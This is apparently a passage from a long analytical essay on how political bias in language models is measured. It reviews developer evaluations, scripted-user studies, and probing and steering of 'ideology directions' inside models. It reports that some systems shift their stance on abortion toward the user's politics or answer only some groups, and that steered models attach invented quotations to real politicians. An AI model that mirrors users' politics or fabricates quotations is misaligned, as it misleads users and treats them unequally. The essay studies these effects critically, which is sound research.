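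GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48 proposals. The results were public, and a model may have recalled some of them or guessed which side would win. Its votes would then partly reflect knowledge of other people's opinions, which a measure of the default stance has to exclude. This would also bring its votes closer to those of whichever party wins most often.

### How developers define political bias

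Unlike most academics, developers want to know whether a product treats political subjects fairly, and its position on a left-right scale is only part of that.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) separates five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the political slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user did not ask for that
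- declining to engage with a political question without a good reason

The test has about 500 questions, five on each topic, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models being tested, grades the answers from 0 to 1. The definition of bias distinguishes opinions in the model's own voice from uneven coverage and from refusals. OpenAI found that refusals were rare and that the most common forms of bias were personal opinions, uneven coverage and amplifying the user's slant.

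The scores measure the amount of bias but not its direction. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and either could come from a model that leans left, leans right, or flatters everyone. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This estimate is hard to compare with the table above because it covers every use of ChatGPT, including non-political ones such as recipes and spreadsheets.

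Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach a topic from opposite sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the tested model helps equally well with both prompts and acknowledges opposing perspectives, and whether it refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Small gaps mean little because the models ran under different conditions, some with a system prompt and some without.

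Anthropic's test has no separate score for opinions that the model presents as its own. Some prompts are requests for an opinion, but many are requests for an essay or an argument on an assigned side. A model could do well on the test if it wrote equally good essays for both parties and favoured one only when giving its own opinion. The test is better at detecting a model that writes strong speeches for liberals and weak ones for conservatives.

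Developers also train models not to reveal a stance. One trait Anthropic has used in training is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. If this training works, the model's measured default stance would be close to neutral. Timoneda counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal, so a balanced paragraph on abortion can meet Anthropic's goal and still be a refusal under his definition.

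### Whether an unstable stance is still a stance

Timoneda argues that an AI system's political behaviour is not a fixed position. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, in which otherwise identical users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk and then asked a political question. On abortion, GPT took a position and moved it towards each user's, Gemma refused to answer anyone, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whoever asked.

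He calls such a pattern a speech regime and writes it as

π(e, s, τ | u, t)

where u is the user's political identity and t the topic. The regime gives the probabilities that the system engages (e), takes a given stance (s), and conveys something implicitly when it takes none (τ). Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 the regime on abortion changed, because the newer version stopped accommodating liberals. According to Timoneda, a score based on the average position would have missed this.

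The obvious reply is that an average with a wide spread is still an average. Suppose a model's answers to 300 prompts average -0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the prompts are independent, the standard error is 0.5 / √300, or about 0.03, so the average is clearly to the left of 0 even though many single answers are to the right of it. Debevc and colleagues split the spread into two parts:

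total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance between prompts

Aldahoul and colleagues found agreement above 0.95 when they repeated identical prompts, but about 0.7 when they changed a verb. Repeating one prompt would have made the models look far more consistent than they are, because it doesn't test how answers change with wording.

The reply works when the answers vary with things that have no political meaning, such as the order of the options or the choice between letters and numbers. There is no reason to prefer one order over another, so it makes sense to average over them. After averaging, the larger Gemma and Qwen models still show a consistent lean.

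A single number for a model's stance works less well when the answers depend on who is asking. If a system answers conservatives at +0.6 and liberals at -0.6, its average is 0 with equal numbers of each and -0.24 with 70% liberals, although the system has not changed. Measuring the default stance only on prompts that signal no political side avoids this problem, but the resulting number does not describe the answers either group will get.

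Refusals are a worse problem because they give no stance to average. Scoring Claude's refusals on abortion as 0 would count them as centrist answers, and dropping them would leave an average based almost entirely on conversations with strong conservatives. Reports are more informative if they give the refusal rate next to the average, broken down by user.

An average can also be stable without reflecting any political stance. Gemma 3 1B, the small model that answered the Political Compass without regard to content, scores near the centre under every persona. A better test than stability is whether the average predicts answers to questions that did not go into it. In Barmettler's results, a model's position on Smartvote did not predict which way it leaned on the referendums (a correlation of -0.25), though with only eight models the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

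## What a probe trained on other people's ideology reveals

Forced choices, refusals and changes of wording make it hard to measure a model's default stance from its answers. Reading the model's activations seems to avoid these problems, since it still has activations when it declines to discuss abortion. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) look inside models for a similar reason. They worry that a model's answers may not match its internal intentions, and they hope to uncover its "internal political states".

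Whether a probe can do this depends on what it has learned to predict. In Kim, Evans and Schein's study, which most later work builds on, the probes learned to predict how members of Congress vote.

### Ranking 552 politicians

Kim and colleagues used three open chat models with about seven billion parameters each: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. Following the method described earlier, they trained a separate probe for every attention head. They fitted each probe on half of the politicians, used it to predict the scores of the other half, and then swapped the halves.

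Each probe's score is its rank correlation, which is 1 if it puts the politicians it wasn't trained on in the right order from left to right and about 0 if the order is random. The best heads reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised this slightly, to between 0.864 and 0.885. Many of the heads with high scores were in the middle layers.

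With a thousand heads to choose from, some will predict well by luck. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians and refitted the probes, and the correlation fell to about 0.15. They also tried small neural networks, which can fit curves as well as straight lines. These did slightly better in two models and slightly worse in the third, so a single direction seems to capture most of the information a head's activations contain about the scores.

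A correlation of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe could achieve most of it just by recognising each politician's party. Suppose the parties are the same size and their scores don't overlap, which is close to the truth. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. To reach 0.85, it would need a rank correlation of only about 0.4 within each party.

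News outlets make a better test because they have no party membership and cast no votes. Kim and colleagues asked the models for a statement from each of 400 outlets, with the answer beginning "[OUTLET] reported that". They compared the probes' predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which has a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst rate each article together. The probes had no further training, and their predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.798 in Llama-2, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. The models therefore can't just be recalling DW-NOMINATE scores.

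The direction still reflects American politics. For 411 political parties around the world, the correlation in Llama-2 was 0.531. It was 0.920 in New Zealand but negative in some other countries.

### Steering with the same probes

Kim and colleagues then used the probes to steer each model's activations left or right as it completed the sentence "Regarding [ISSUE], I believe that" for nine issues. They varied the strength of the steering and the number of attention heads steered, which produced 1,134 statements. GPT-4o rated the politics of each statement on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 statements, its ratings agreed closely (0.91) with the average rating from three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans.

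Steering the models further right produced more conservative statements. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between steering strength and the statements' ratings was 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, perhaps because common opinions vary more on these topics than on free speech or trust in science.

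Steering also worked on events that happened after Llama-2's training data ended. The model supported a 2024 law on nuclear power whichever way it was steered. It stressed the climate crisis and marginalised communities when steered left, and national security and the danger of relying on Russia and China when steered right.

The method is fairly crude. When steered strongly to the right, Llama-2 wrote that everyone should be able to marry a person of their choice regardless of gender, and in the next sentence that marriage should be between a man and a woman. With even stronger steering in either direction, fewer than 40% of responses were coherent.

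### Whose ideology the labels describe

The scores in the training data describe politicians and the ratings in the news test describe outlets, so accurate predictions are evidence about the ideology the model attributes to others. As with the four invented models earlier, the probes could be equally accurate whichever way the Assistant itself leaned.

A control experiment supports this reading. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the Llama-2 experiment and got the same best result, 0.854. He then put the same names into a prompt that had nothing to do with politics and asked only for the letters in reverse order. The probes still worked surprisingly well:

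| Model | Statement by the politician | Politician's name in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.854 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.881 | 0.682 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.833 | 0.692 |

A model about to write Rand Paul's name backwards ("luaP dnaR") is not expressing his view on gun control or its own, so much of the signal comes from the name. Knowledge of each politician's party could plausibly produce correlations as high as those in the right-hand column. Asking for a statement does add to the signal, possibly because the model is preparing to speak as the politician.

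Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applied the same kind of probe to pictures, using a direction learned from politicians' names to read a model's activations while it processed 550 official portraits of members of Congress. Such a reading, if accurate, describes the ideology of the person in the photograph.

Researchers differ in how carefully they describe such results. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), which uses activations to forecast people's political preferences, states that its findings "do not imply LLMs hold political beliefs". Hu and colleagues, who learned their directions from about 10,000 statements labelled left or right, are less cautious and describe detection as finding "the model's internal stance". But their example is predicting how left- or right-leaning a model considers a sentence, which is a judgement about the text.

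### From a readable ideology to a slanted model

The inference from these probes to a slant needs more premises than people usually state. Spelled out, it might run as follows:

1. A probe can read the ideology of speakers and texts from a model's activations.
2. The model uses the same direction when it writes.
3. When the Assistant speaks for itself, its activations lie to the left or right of the neutral point on that direction.
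4. Therefore, the Assistant's answers are slanted to that side.

The evidence for the opening premise is good, at least for American politics. The model uses the direction in some layers but apparently not in others. In Llama-2, steering attention heads in layers 1 to 21 changed the politics of the generated text (a correlation of 0.540), while steering heads in layers 22 to 32 had no detectable effect (a correlation of -0.022).

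The later heads still contain the information. One head in layer 26 predicted politicians' scores at 0.840, almost as well as the best head in the model. Perhaps the later heads carry traces of information that earlier layers have already used. Someone who chose the layer 26 head for its accuracy and inferred a slant from it would be relying on a signal with no evident influence on what the model writes.

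The premise about the Assistant's own position is the hardest to support, because much of what an Assistant writes about politics reports other people's views. Kim and colleagues show this with an essay on immigration by Mistral, in which they coloured each token by the probe's reading. The reading was liberal where the essay gave the arguments of immigration's supporters and conservative where it gave those of its opponents, so the probe tracked the view being voiced. A conservative reading in the middle of this essay is evidence that the essay is presenting the opponents' case, as a fair essay must at some point.

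Averaging over a whole essay doesn't fully solve the problem. In a second essay, on abortion, Mistral presented both sides and later added that "the right to choose is a fundamental human right". That sentence comes closest to a view of the Assistant's own, but it contributes only a few tokens to the average. These essays are only illustrations, and the researchers leave a systematic test of the token-by-token readings to future work.

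Mistral, Llama-2 and Vicuna each wrote 90 essays in response to requests such as "Summarize the debate on abortion in the United States", with no persona and no steering. On the scale from -1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), the average reading was 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama-2 and 0.048 for Vicuna. According to the paper, the results "possibly indicate conservative skew" for Mistral.

This is a tentative remark, and it fits poorly with the steering experiment. With the steering switched off, Mistral's statements received a liberal rating on average, and so did those of the other two models. (The rating prompt printed in the paper's appendix gives liberal statements high numbers, while the analysis treats low numbers as liberal. The researchers presumably reversed the scale, since the sample statements do become more conservative as the push to the right grows.)

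I think the probe's zero point is a more likely cause of the conflict than the essays are, because the same mismatch appears in all three models. But the prompts could also explain it. A request to summarise a debate calls for both sides, whereas "Regarding abortion, I believe that" more or less forces the Assistant to take one. Nobody rated the essays, so Mistral's might really lean slightly right while its opinions lean left.

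### Where a probe puts its zero

The meaning of a 0 reading depends on the data used to train the probe, so 0 is not necessarily politically neutral. Kim and colleagues' choice of training data makes 0 a predicted DW-NOMINATE score of 0, which represents a voting record between those of the two parties in Congress.

The mix of politicians in the sample also affects the scores. An ordinary regression includes a constant term, which ensures that an input with average activations gets the average score. Suppose half of the sample are Republicans with an average score of +0.5 and half are Democrats with an average of -0.4. A text whose activations match the sample average would then get +0.05, even if it had no political content. If the sample contained only the Democrats, a text that matched their average would get -0.4. The formula in the paper has no constant term. Under that formula, activations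 that are all 0 get a score of 0, but there is no reason to think of that point as neutral either.

Moving the probe to a new kind of text can shift the readings again. An essay differs from a prompt ending "In 2019, Rand Paul said that" in its length and formality as well as its politics. Any of these differences may move the activations along the direction. In the simplest case,

reading = k × (position voiced) + c

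where k sets the scale and c is an offset that depends on the kind of text. A probe's accuracy on politicians does not reveal what c is for essays.

In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam trained a probe to tell Republican from Democratic members of Congress by the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 190,491 of their tweets. The probe's average reading was -0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican ones. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam then gave the same model 84 unfinished sentences, on subjects from abortion to the best way to cook a steak. The average reading was 0.169, and nearly all the readings were above 0.

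Taken at face value, this would make Llama about twice as Republican as the Republicans in Congress, but Tam judged the model's continuations to be balanced, without using independent raters. On abortion, for example, Llama called the subject complex and listed arguments on both sides.

Tam used a sparse autoencoder to find out where the 0.169 came from. This tool splits activations into a constant and a set of recurring features. The constant accounted for 68% of the reading, and most of the rest came from a single feature that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal language. Tam counted 20 of the tweets that activated this feature most, and 18 were by Republicans. Post-training has taught Llama to answer in this style, so its formatting alone moves the reading to the right. Five features with recognisable policy content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy of gun control,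 were inactive on all 84 prompts.

Tam attributes the constant, 0.114, to the average position of congressional tweets. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because combining two groups of tweets that average -0.086 and 0.080 cannot produce an average of 0.114. Whatever its source, the constant is part of the autoencoder and is the same for every text, so it carries no information about the Assistant's politics.

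### A reading that would bear on slant

Activations could still help measure a model's slant if researchers took readings from the Assistant's own turn, in response to neutral prompts, and checked them against the rated answers of models with known differences in slant.

To measure the Assistant's own stance, researchers would need to apply the probe to the Assistant's turn, because readings from the user's message may reflect the user's politics. Within that turn, they would also need to separate passages that report what Republicans or Democrats think from passages in which the Assistant speaks for itself.

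The prompts should also suggest as little as possible about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel had their six models describe who was likely to be asking a survey question. Of the 353 usable descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster or someone similar, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. Ordinary requests, such as one for an explanation of background checks, seem less likely to suggest a pollster, though they may suggest another kind of asker.

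Comparing the probe's readings with rated answers would show which reading corresponds to political neutrality. This requires several models that differ in slant, which are not hard to make. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier project, PoliTune, that trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the same models. Suppose raters place the answers of three such versions at -0.4, 0 and +0.4, and the probe reads 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 while they write. Neutral then corresponds to a reading of 0.15, and a change of 0.1 in the reading corresponds to a change of 0.4 in slant. A fourth version with a reading of 0.10 should have a slant of -0.2, even though its reading is on the conservative side of zero. Raters could test this prediction by scoring its answers.

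The readings might also stay the same while the ratings differ. In that case, the slant would not depend on the ideology direction, as with the invented Assistant that brought up gun deaths out of habit.

It helps to compare versions of a single model, because the activations of different models, such as Llama and Mistral, have no common coordinates, and each model needs its own probe with its own zero. But Tam warns against treating the base model's readings as partisan when the probe comes from the Instruct version, since post-training changes which features are active. Before comparing versions, researchers would have to confirm that the probe still ranks politicians correctly in each one.

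Refusals would still be a problem, because to apply the scale to them we would have to assume that it works the same way for refusals as for rated answers.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that has done all of this. Tam reports readings on mostly neutral prompts, but only from one model family and without independent ratings. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) comes close in a different way, because it scores models' own answers. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer left-leaning (-1) or right-leaning (1), and most of the models score as left-leaning. The researchers then replace the activations of certain "political neurons" to test whether these encode the stance. This links a model's internals to its rated answers, but doesn't show that a reading can predict how slanted a new model will be. The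 two labels also leave no obvious place for balanced answers.

Kim and colleagues already had much of the necessary material, including 270 essays that their three models wrote on neutral prompts, a probe reading for every token, and a rating method that agreed well with human judgement. Rating the essays with this method would show whether Mistral's really lean right. Three models would still be too few to calibrate a probe, particularly as all three gave liberal opinions when asked.

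## What steering along an ideology direction reveals

When Kim, Evans and Schein steered their models to the right along an ideology direction, the models wrote more conservative statements. A steering result like this might support any of three claims, and the claim that the researchers have found the source of a model's politics needs the most evidence.

### Three claims and the experiments they need

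- The direction can change the position a text expresses.
- The model normally uses the direction when it writes about politics.
- The Assistant's default stance arises from its place on the direction.

To show that a direction can change a text's position, researchers need to steer the activations both ways along it and have raters compare the results with unsteered text from the same prompts. They also need to try other directions, because any large change to the activations may alter what a model writes. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that steering along emotion directions shifted answers to concrete policy questions but not partisan identity. A shift in policy answers is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents ideology in particular.

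Showing that the model normally uses the direction is harder, because steering can change the output even along a direction the model doesn't normally use. A better experiment, called activation patching, uses values that occur in ordinary writing. The researcher records the model's position on the direction while it writes a speech as Rand Paul, then inserts that value while it writes one as Ilhan Omar. If the model uses the direction, Omar's speech should become more conservative.

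Patching can mislead as well, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates. Imagine a layer with just three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and suppose that

position of the text = 2h₂ + h₃

Both h₁ and h₃ equal the speaker's position (-1 for Omar and +1 for Paul), while h₂ is always 0. Only h₃ affects the political content of the text, because h₂ never varies and later layers don't use h₁.

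The direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally contributes nothing to the model's ordinary writing, but a probe along it predicts the speaker perfectly because of h₁. Patching Paul's value into Omar's speech changes the three numbers from (-1, 0, -1) to (0, 1, -1) and moves the text from -1 to +1, where Paul's would be. The patch works only because it gives h₂ a value it never normally has. Ablating the direction instead changes Omar's numbers to (-0.5, 0.5, -1) and moves the text to 0, which looks like perfect neutrality.

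The remedy is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers and patch only the rest. Here the rest is h₂, which is 0 for both speakers, so the patch has no effect.

Testing the claim about the default stance requires an experiment on the Assistant's own answers. Researchers would measure the Assistant's slant on neutral prompts, set its position on the ideology direction to that of centrist speakers, and measure the slant again. If the slant disappears, and removing a random direction doesn't have the same effect, the ideology direction is probably the source of the slant. If the slant remains, it comes from something else, like the offset in the invented models described earlier.

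### A partisan direction from 190,491 tweets

*The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam's study of congressional tweets, adds steering and ablation to the probe described earlier. Tam trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using tweets posted between 2016 and 2023. The probes did little better than chance in the earliest layers but performed well from layer 14 onwards. Tam intervened at layer 18 because the direction was stable there and enough layers remained for a change to affect the text.

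The probe at layer 18 has an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets it was not fitted to. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen Republican tweet a more Republican reading than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When Tam asked the model for each author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time, while the probe had an AUC of 0.945. Tam infers from this gap that the model encodes more partisan information than it reports, and that it uses this information in its framing, tone and choice of sources. However, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because an AUC of 0.945 doesn't mean that the probe classifies 94.5% of tweets correctly.

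Some tweets reveal nothing about party. Tam's example is Rand Paul, who wishes his followers a happy Festivus every December. Suppose a third of each party's tweets are like this and get readings in the middle, while the probe separates all the others perfectly. It can put a pair in the wrong order only if both tweets are uninformative, and then it does so half the time:

AUC = 1 - ½ × (⅓)² ≈ 0.94

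If the same probe had to name a party for every tweet, it would get half of the uninformative third wrong:

accuracy = 1 - ½ × ⅓ ≈ 83%

So a fairer comparison would be between 64.4% and about 83%. The remaining gap could be because the probe learned from thousands of labelled tweets while the model answered without any examples, so the gap is not evidence that party affects the model's tone.

### Who seems to be speaking

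Tam then intervened while the model completed 150 prompts, most of them on contested issues. The pushes to the left and right were equivalent to 15% to 30% of the size of the activations. These are the five political examples in the paper:

| Opening | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | be a step back for patients and doctors | give everyone fairer, comprehensive cover | be "a nightmare for taxpayers", according to Republican congressman Mo Brooks |
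| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | help low-paid workers but might cost jobs | benefit workers, according to the Economic Policy Institute | cost families $1,200 a year, according to the Cato Institute |
| Repealing Obamacare would | lead to a public health crisis | be "reckless", according to Democratic senator Harry Reid | raise costs for people with existing conditions, with three medical associations opposed |
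| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a disaster for democracy, under Jonathan Turley's byline | a "grave threat", according to Barack Obama | "a power grab by Trump", though a court of 13 would be constitutional |
| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate | the progressive wing of his party | "the radical left", under Michael Barone's byline |

Steering changes the position as expected on Medicare and the minimum wage. On Obamacare, steering in either direction produces the Democratic position of opposing repeal. On the Supreme Court, the results are nearly reversed. Adding seats was mainly a demand of the Democratic left, but steering left produces opposition to it. When steered right, the model starts confusedly and then defends the legality of adding seats.

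The cited sources match the steering direction more reliably. Seven of the ten steered completions cite a person or organisation, and in all but the one citing medical associations, the source belongs to the side the model was steered towards. Tam could not trace the quotations to anything these people had said, so the model seems to have attributed made-up quotations to plausible speakers.

This pattern makes sense because the probe learned from labels that distinguish Democratic authors from Republican ones, not support for a policy from opposition to it. A push to the left might make the text sound more like something a Democrat would write or share, and a Democrat could well share a warning from Obama. If so, steering changes who seems to be speaking more than it changes what the text endorses.

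Five examples out of 150 can only suggest this. Tam describes the changes as systematic and predictable but doesn't report how many completions moved in the expected direction. In the follow-up study, Tam acknowledges that amplification sometimes produced left-leaning text where right-leaning text was expected, and vice versa.

The Assistant is also probably not the speaker in these examples. "Medicare for All would" could be the start of someone else's sentence, and a natural way to continue it is to write the rest of that person's article. The bylines in the table fit this reading, and one includes a date and time of publication.

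Some prompts without explicit political content were full questions, but the model's answers still read like documents. Asked what the American Dream means today, the model produced a blurb for a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates when Tam pushed it left, and a summary of an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour* when Tam pushed it right. In a list of places to move to, the same method replaced Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle with cheaper cities such as Omaha and Tulsa. Advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

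The base model imitates authors in this way without any steering. In Tam's follow-up, it continued "The ACLU fights for" in the first person plural, as if the organisation were writing. It wrote that abortion access is "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All is "a disaster for the American people". Few people hold both views, but two different authors could easily hold one each.

The unsteered Instruct model, by contrast, sounded like the Assistant when it began its reply to the Medicare prompt by explaining that Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform. The completions in the table do not sound like the Assistant, perhaps because the two studies presented the prompts differently or because the interventions disrupted its usual style. Either way, these completions are poor evidence of the Assistant's default stance.

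### What ablation leaves behind

If the model's slant came from the partisan direction, removing the direction should leave neutral text. This happens in some of Tam's examples, where the description of Sanders becomes a bland biography and the minimum wage answer is balanced. But the Medicare completion is conservative and the Obamacare one is liberal. Tam also counts the Supreme Court completion as left-leaning, although the printed text calls court packing a disaster and would suit a conservative newspaper.

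Tam offers three explanations for the left-leaning results, which may all be partly true:

- The model leans left because of its training text or the preferences of the people who rated its answers, and this lean is spread throughout its weights.
- Partisanship occupies several directions, and the ablation removed only one.
- The partisan signal re-emerges in later layers after its removal at layer 18.

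Further ablations could separate these explanations, but they would first require ratings of the model's unsteered answers, which the paper doesn't provide. Without those ratings, nobody can tell whether the model already had a lean before the ablation or the ablation caused it.

Researchers could then remove the direction at layer 18 and train a new probe there. If the new probe can still distinguish the parties, they would remove its direction too, and repeat this until no probe does better than chance. If the model's lean then disappears, it depended on the additional directions. If the lean persists, they would train probes on the later layers and remove any partisan signal that has returned. If the lean disappears only after this step, it depended on that signal.

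If a lean remains after all of this, it probably comes from something other than partisan information that a linear probe can read, as the explanation about the weights predicts. Researchers would also need to remove an equal number of random directions for comparison, because removing directions can damage the model, and a damaged model may write bland text that looks neutral.

None of the three explanations accounts for the conservative completion about Medicare. The unsteered answer in the follow-up study was neutral, so if the two set-ups are comparable, the ablation introduced a conservative lean rather than failing to remove an existing one.

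Tam's ablation sets the reading on the direction to 0, which makes the results even harder to interpret. In the follow-up, the unsteered Instruct model had an average reading of 0.169, while the average readings for Republican and Democratic tweets differed by only 0.166. If the same holds for these prompts, ablation also pushes the model to the left by about as much as the difference between the parties' average tweets. That push could explain the liberal answer on Obamacare, but it clearly doesn't explain the conservative answer on Medicare.

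Tam's follow-up is also relevant to whether the model normally uses the direction. Tam steered the base and Instruct models with single features, including one for attacks on Joe Biden and one for progressive advocacy. With the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described their aims neutrally. Yet at its strongest, steering with this feature changed the reading by 1.46, almost nine times the difference between the parties' average tweets.

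The reading shifted equally in both models. This shift follows from arithmetic alone, as in the earlier two-number example, but Tam treats it as evidence that the Instruct model's representations still respond to steering.

Tam concludes that post-training has cut the causal pathway from partisan features to the text, but this seems too strong, because steering along the whole direction did change the Instruct model's text in the earlier study. The two results are compatible if the direction can influence the Instruct model but has little effect on its ordinary answers. The features with policy content were inactive on all 84 prompts in the follow-up, which supports this reading. The steering evidence is weaker, since it covers only 12 prompts and Tam judged the outputs without independent raters.

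### Does the model mirror its user?

*The Amplifying Mirror* also claims that when the model infers a user's partisan leaning, it produces output that matches. Some systems do behave this way. In Timoneda's scripted conversations, GPT moved its position on abortion towards each user's.

But Tam's experiments do not test whether a user's politics would move the model along the direction, because none of the reported interventions varies who the user is. Tam changes the activations directly and leaves the prompt the same, which shows only the effect of moving the model that way.

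The probe's labels give the party of each tweet's author, who may not be the user. If a Democratic staffer pastes in a tweet by Rand Paul and asks for a rebuttal, a direction that tracks authors should score the tweet as Republican, whereas one that tracks users would have to respond to the staffer's party.

To test for mirroring, researchers could have Democratic and Republican users ask the same questions after revealing their party in conversation. If the answers differ, researchers could remove the ideology direction and see whether the difference shrinks. Any difference that remains would mean that the model adapts to its users in some other way, perhaps through a separate representation of the user.

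In the follow-up, Tam presents the mechanism more cautiously. Partisan features pushing in opposite directions nearly cancel out in the Instruct model, and a small shift caused by its representation of the user could make one side outweigh the other. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the follow-up doesn't vary the user either.

### The same push in different tasks

If a direction represented the model's own political position, steering the model along it should have consistent effects across tasks. Zhang (2025) tested this on Llama-2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the probing method of Kim and colleagues.

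In one task, the models judged whether each of 240 policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. GPT-4o mini had written the statements in the names of 40 members of Congress. Llama-2 labelled most of them conservative when Zhang steered it strongly to the left, and most of them liberal when steered to the right. This resembles a partisan who thinks everyone else belongs to the other side, and Zhang compares it to confirmation bias.

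Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite. The table gives the correlation between the strength of the push and the average label. A negative correlation means that pushing a model one way made it place the statements on the other side.

| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | -0.98 | -0.99 | -0.97 | -0.72 | -0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | -0.67 | 0.35 | -0.99 | -0.91 | -0.81 |
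| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | -0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The scoring rule in the paper would give these correlations the opposite signs. Zhang presumably reversed the labels in the analysis, since the description of Llama-2's answers matches the table. Each correlation uses averages at only seven steering strengths, so it measures how steady the trend is, not how large.

Steering changed the ideology labels the models gave to other people's statements, so it affects more than the positions the models express. Because steering to the left can make one model's labels more conservative and another's more liberal, the change in labels doesn't show either model's own political stance.

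In the voting task, the models were prompted to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump "as a liberal" or "as a conservative". With the liberal persona, they chose Biden almost regardless of steering. With the conservative persona, steering to the right made Llama 3.1 choose Trump more often but made Llama-2 choose Biden more often.

Zhang's 2026 thesis suggests that the persona instruction may fix the model's state too firmly for steering to change it, and that post-training gives the models a preference for Biden. The prompt's wording offers a simpler explanation for the liberal personas. The answer begins "The person would most likely vote for", so the task seems to measure knowledge of how partisans vote. That knowledge needn't change with the speaker's politics, since a conservative commentator would also predict that a liberal votes for Biden. The wording doesn't explain Llama-2's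 odd response to the conservative persona.

The remaining task is the closest to the Assistant's ordinary work. Zhang asked Llama-2 to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language, and GPT-5 rated the results. Steering the model left or right shifted the rewrites in the same political direction. For example, when steered left, the model added a reference to "systemic oppression" to a statement about privacy and the safety of transgender students. When steered right, its rewrite of the same statement was partly incoherent.

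So a direction learned from politicians' names can change what the Assistant presents as neutral, but Zhang did not test whether removing the direction would change the slant of the unsteered rewrites.

### Steering across languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on the Political Compass Test. They trained probes on 2,560 English texts, half liberal and half conservative, and used the probes to select 256 attention heads, a quarter of the total. Steering moved the model's English answers in the intended direction with all 11 wordings of the prompt.

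Gurgurov and colleagues steered with the difference between the average activations for liberal and conservative texts instead of the probe's weights, because earlier work had found this more effective. Tam found that a direction of this kind was a much poorer probe, with an AUC of 0.715. The direction that best predicts ideology may therefore not be the one that best changes the text, which is another reason not to infer a direction's influence from a probe's accuracy.

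The English directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that the model's representation of ideology is partly shared between languages. But steering often damaged the answers. The table gives the average number of useless replies to the test's 62 statements at a steering strength of 25.

| Language | No steering | Pushed towards conservative | Pushed towards liberal |
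|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

When steered towards liberal answers in Turkish, the model gave no usable reply to more than half of the statements. Its position on the compass depends only on the statements it did answer, so part of the apparent shift could come from the missing answers.

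Without steering, answers across the seven models in the study were usually further to the libertarian left in English than in languages such as Turkish and Slovenian. Steering could have helped to explain these differences. If they arise from the ideology direction, setting a model to the same position on that direction in every language should bring its answers closer together. The differences should remain if they arise from the translations or from uneven language skills. Gurgurov and colleagues pushed the model towards each side but did not try to equalise its position across languages.

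*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) proposes a method that comes closer to this. It aligns the activations for each language with those for English, then steers all the languages along one shared direction to reduce political bias. The paper calls this the "bias direction", but derives it from contrasting pairs of Political Compass statements, which can identify a direction that separates political positions even in a model with no slant.

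## Whether a represented ideology belongs to the speaker, the user or the model

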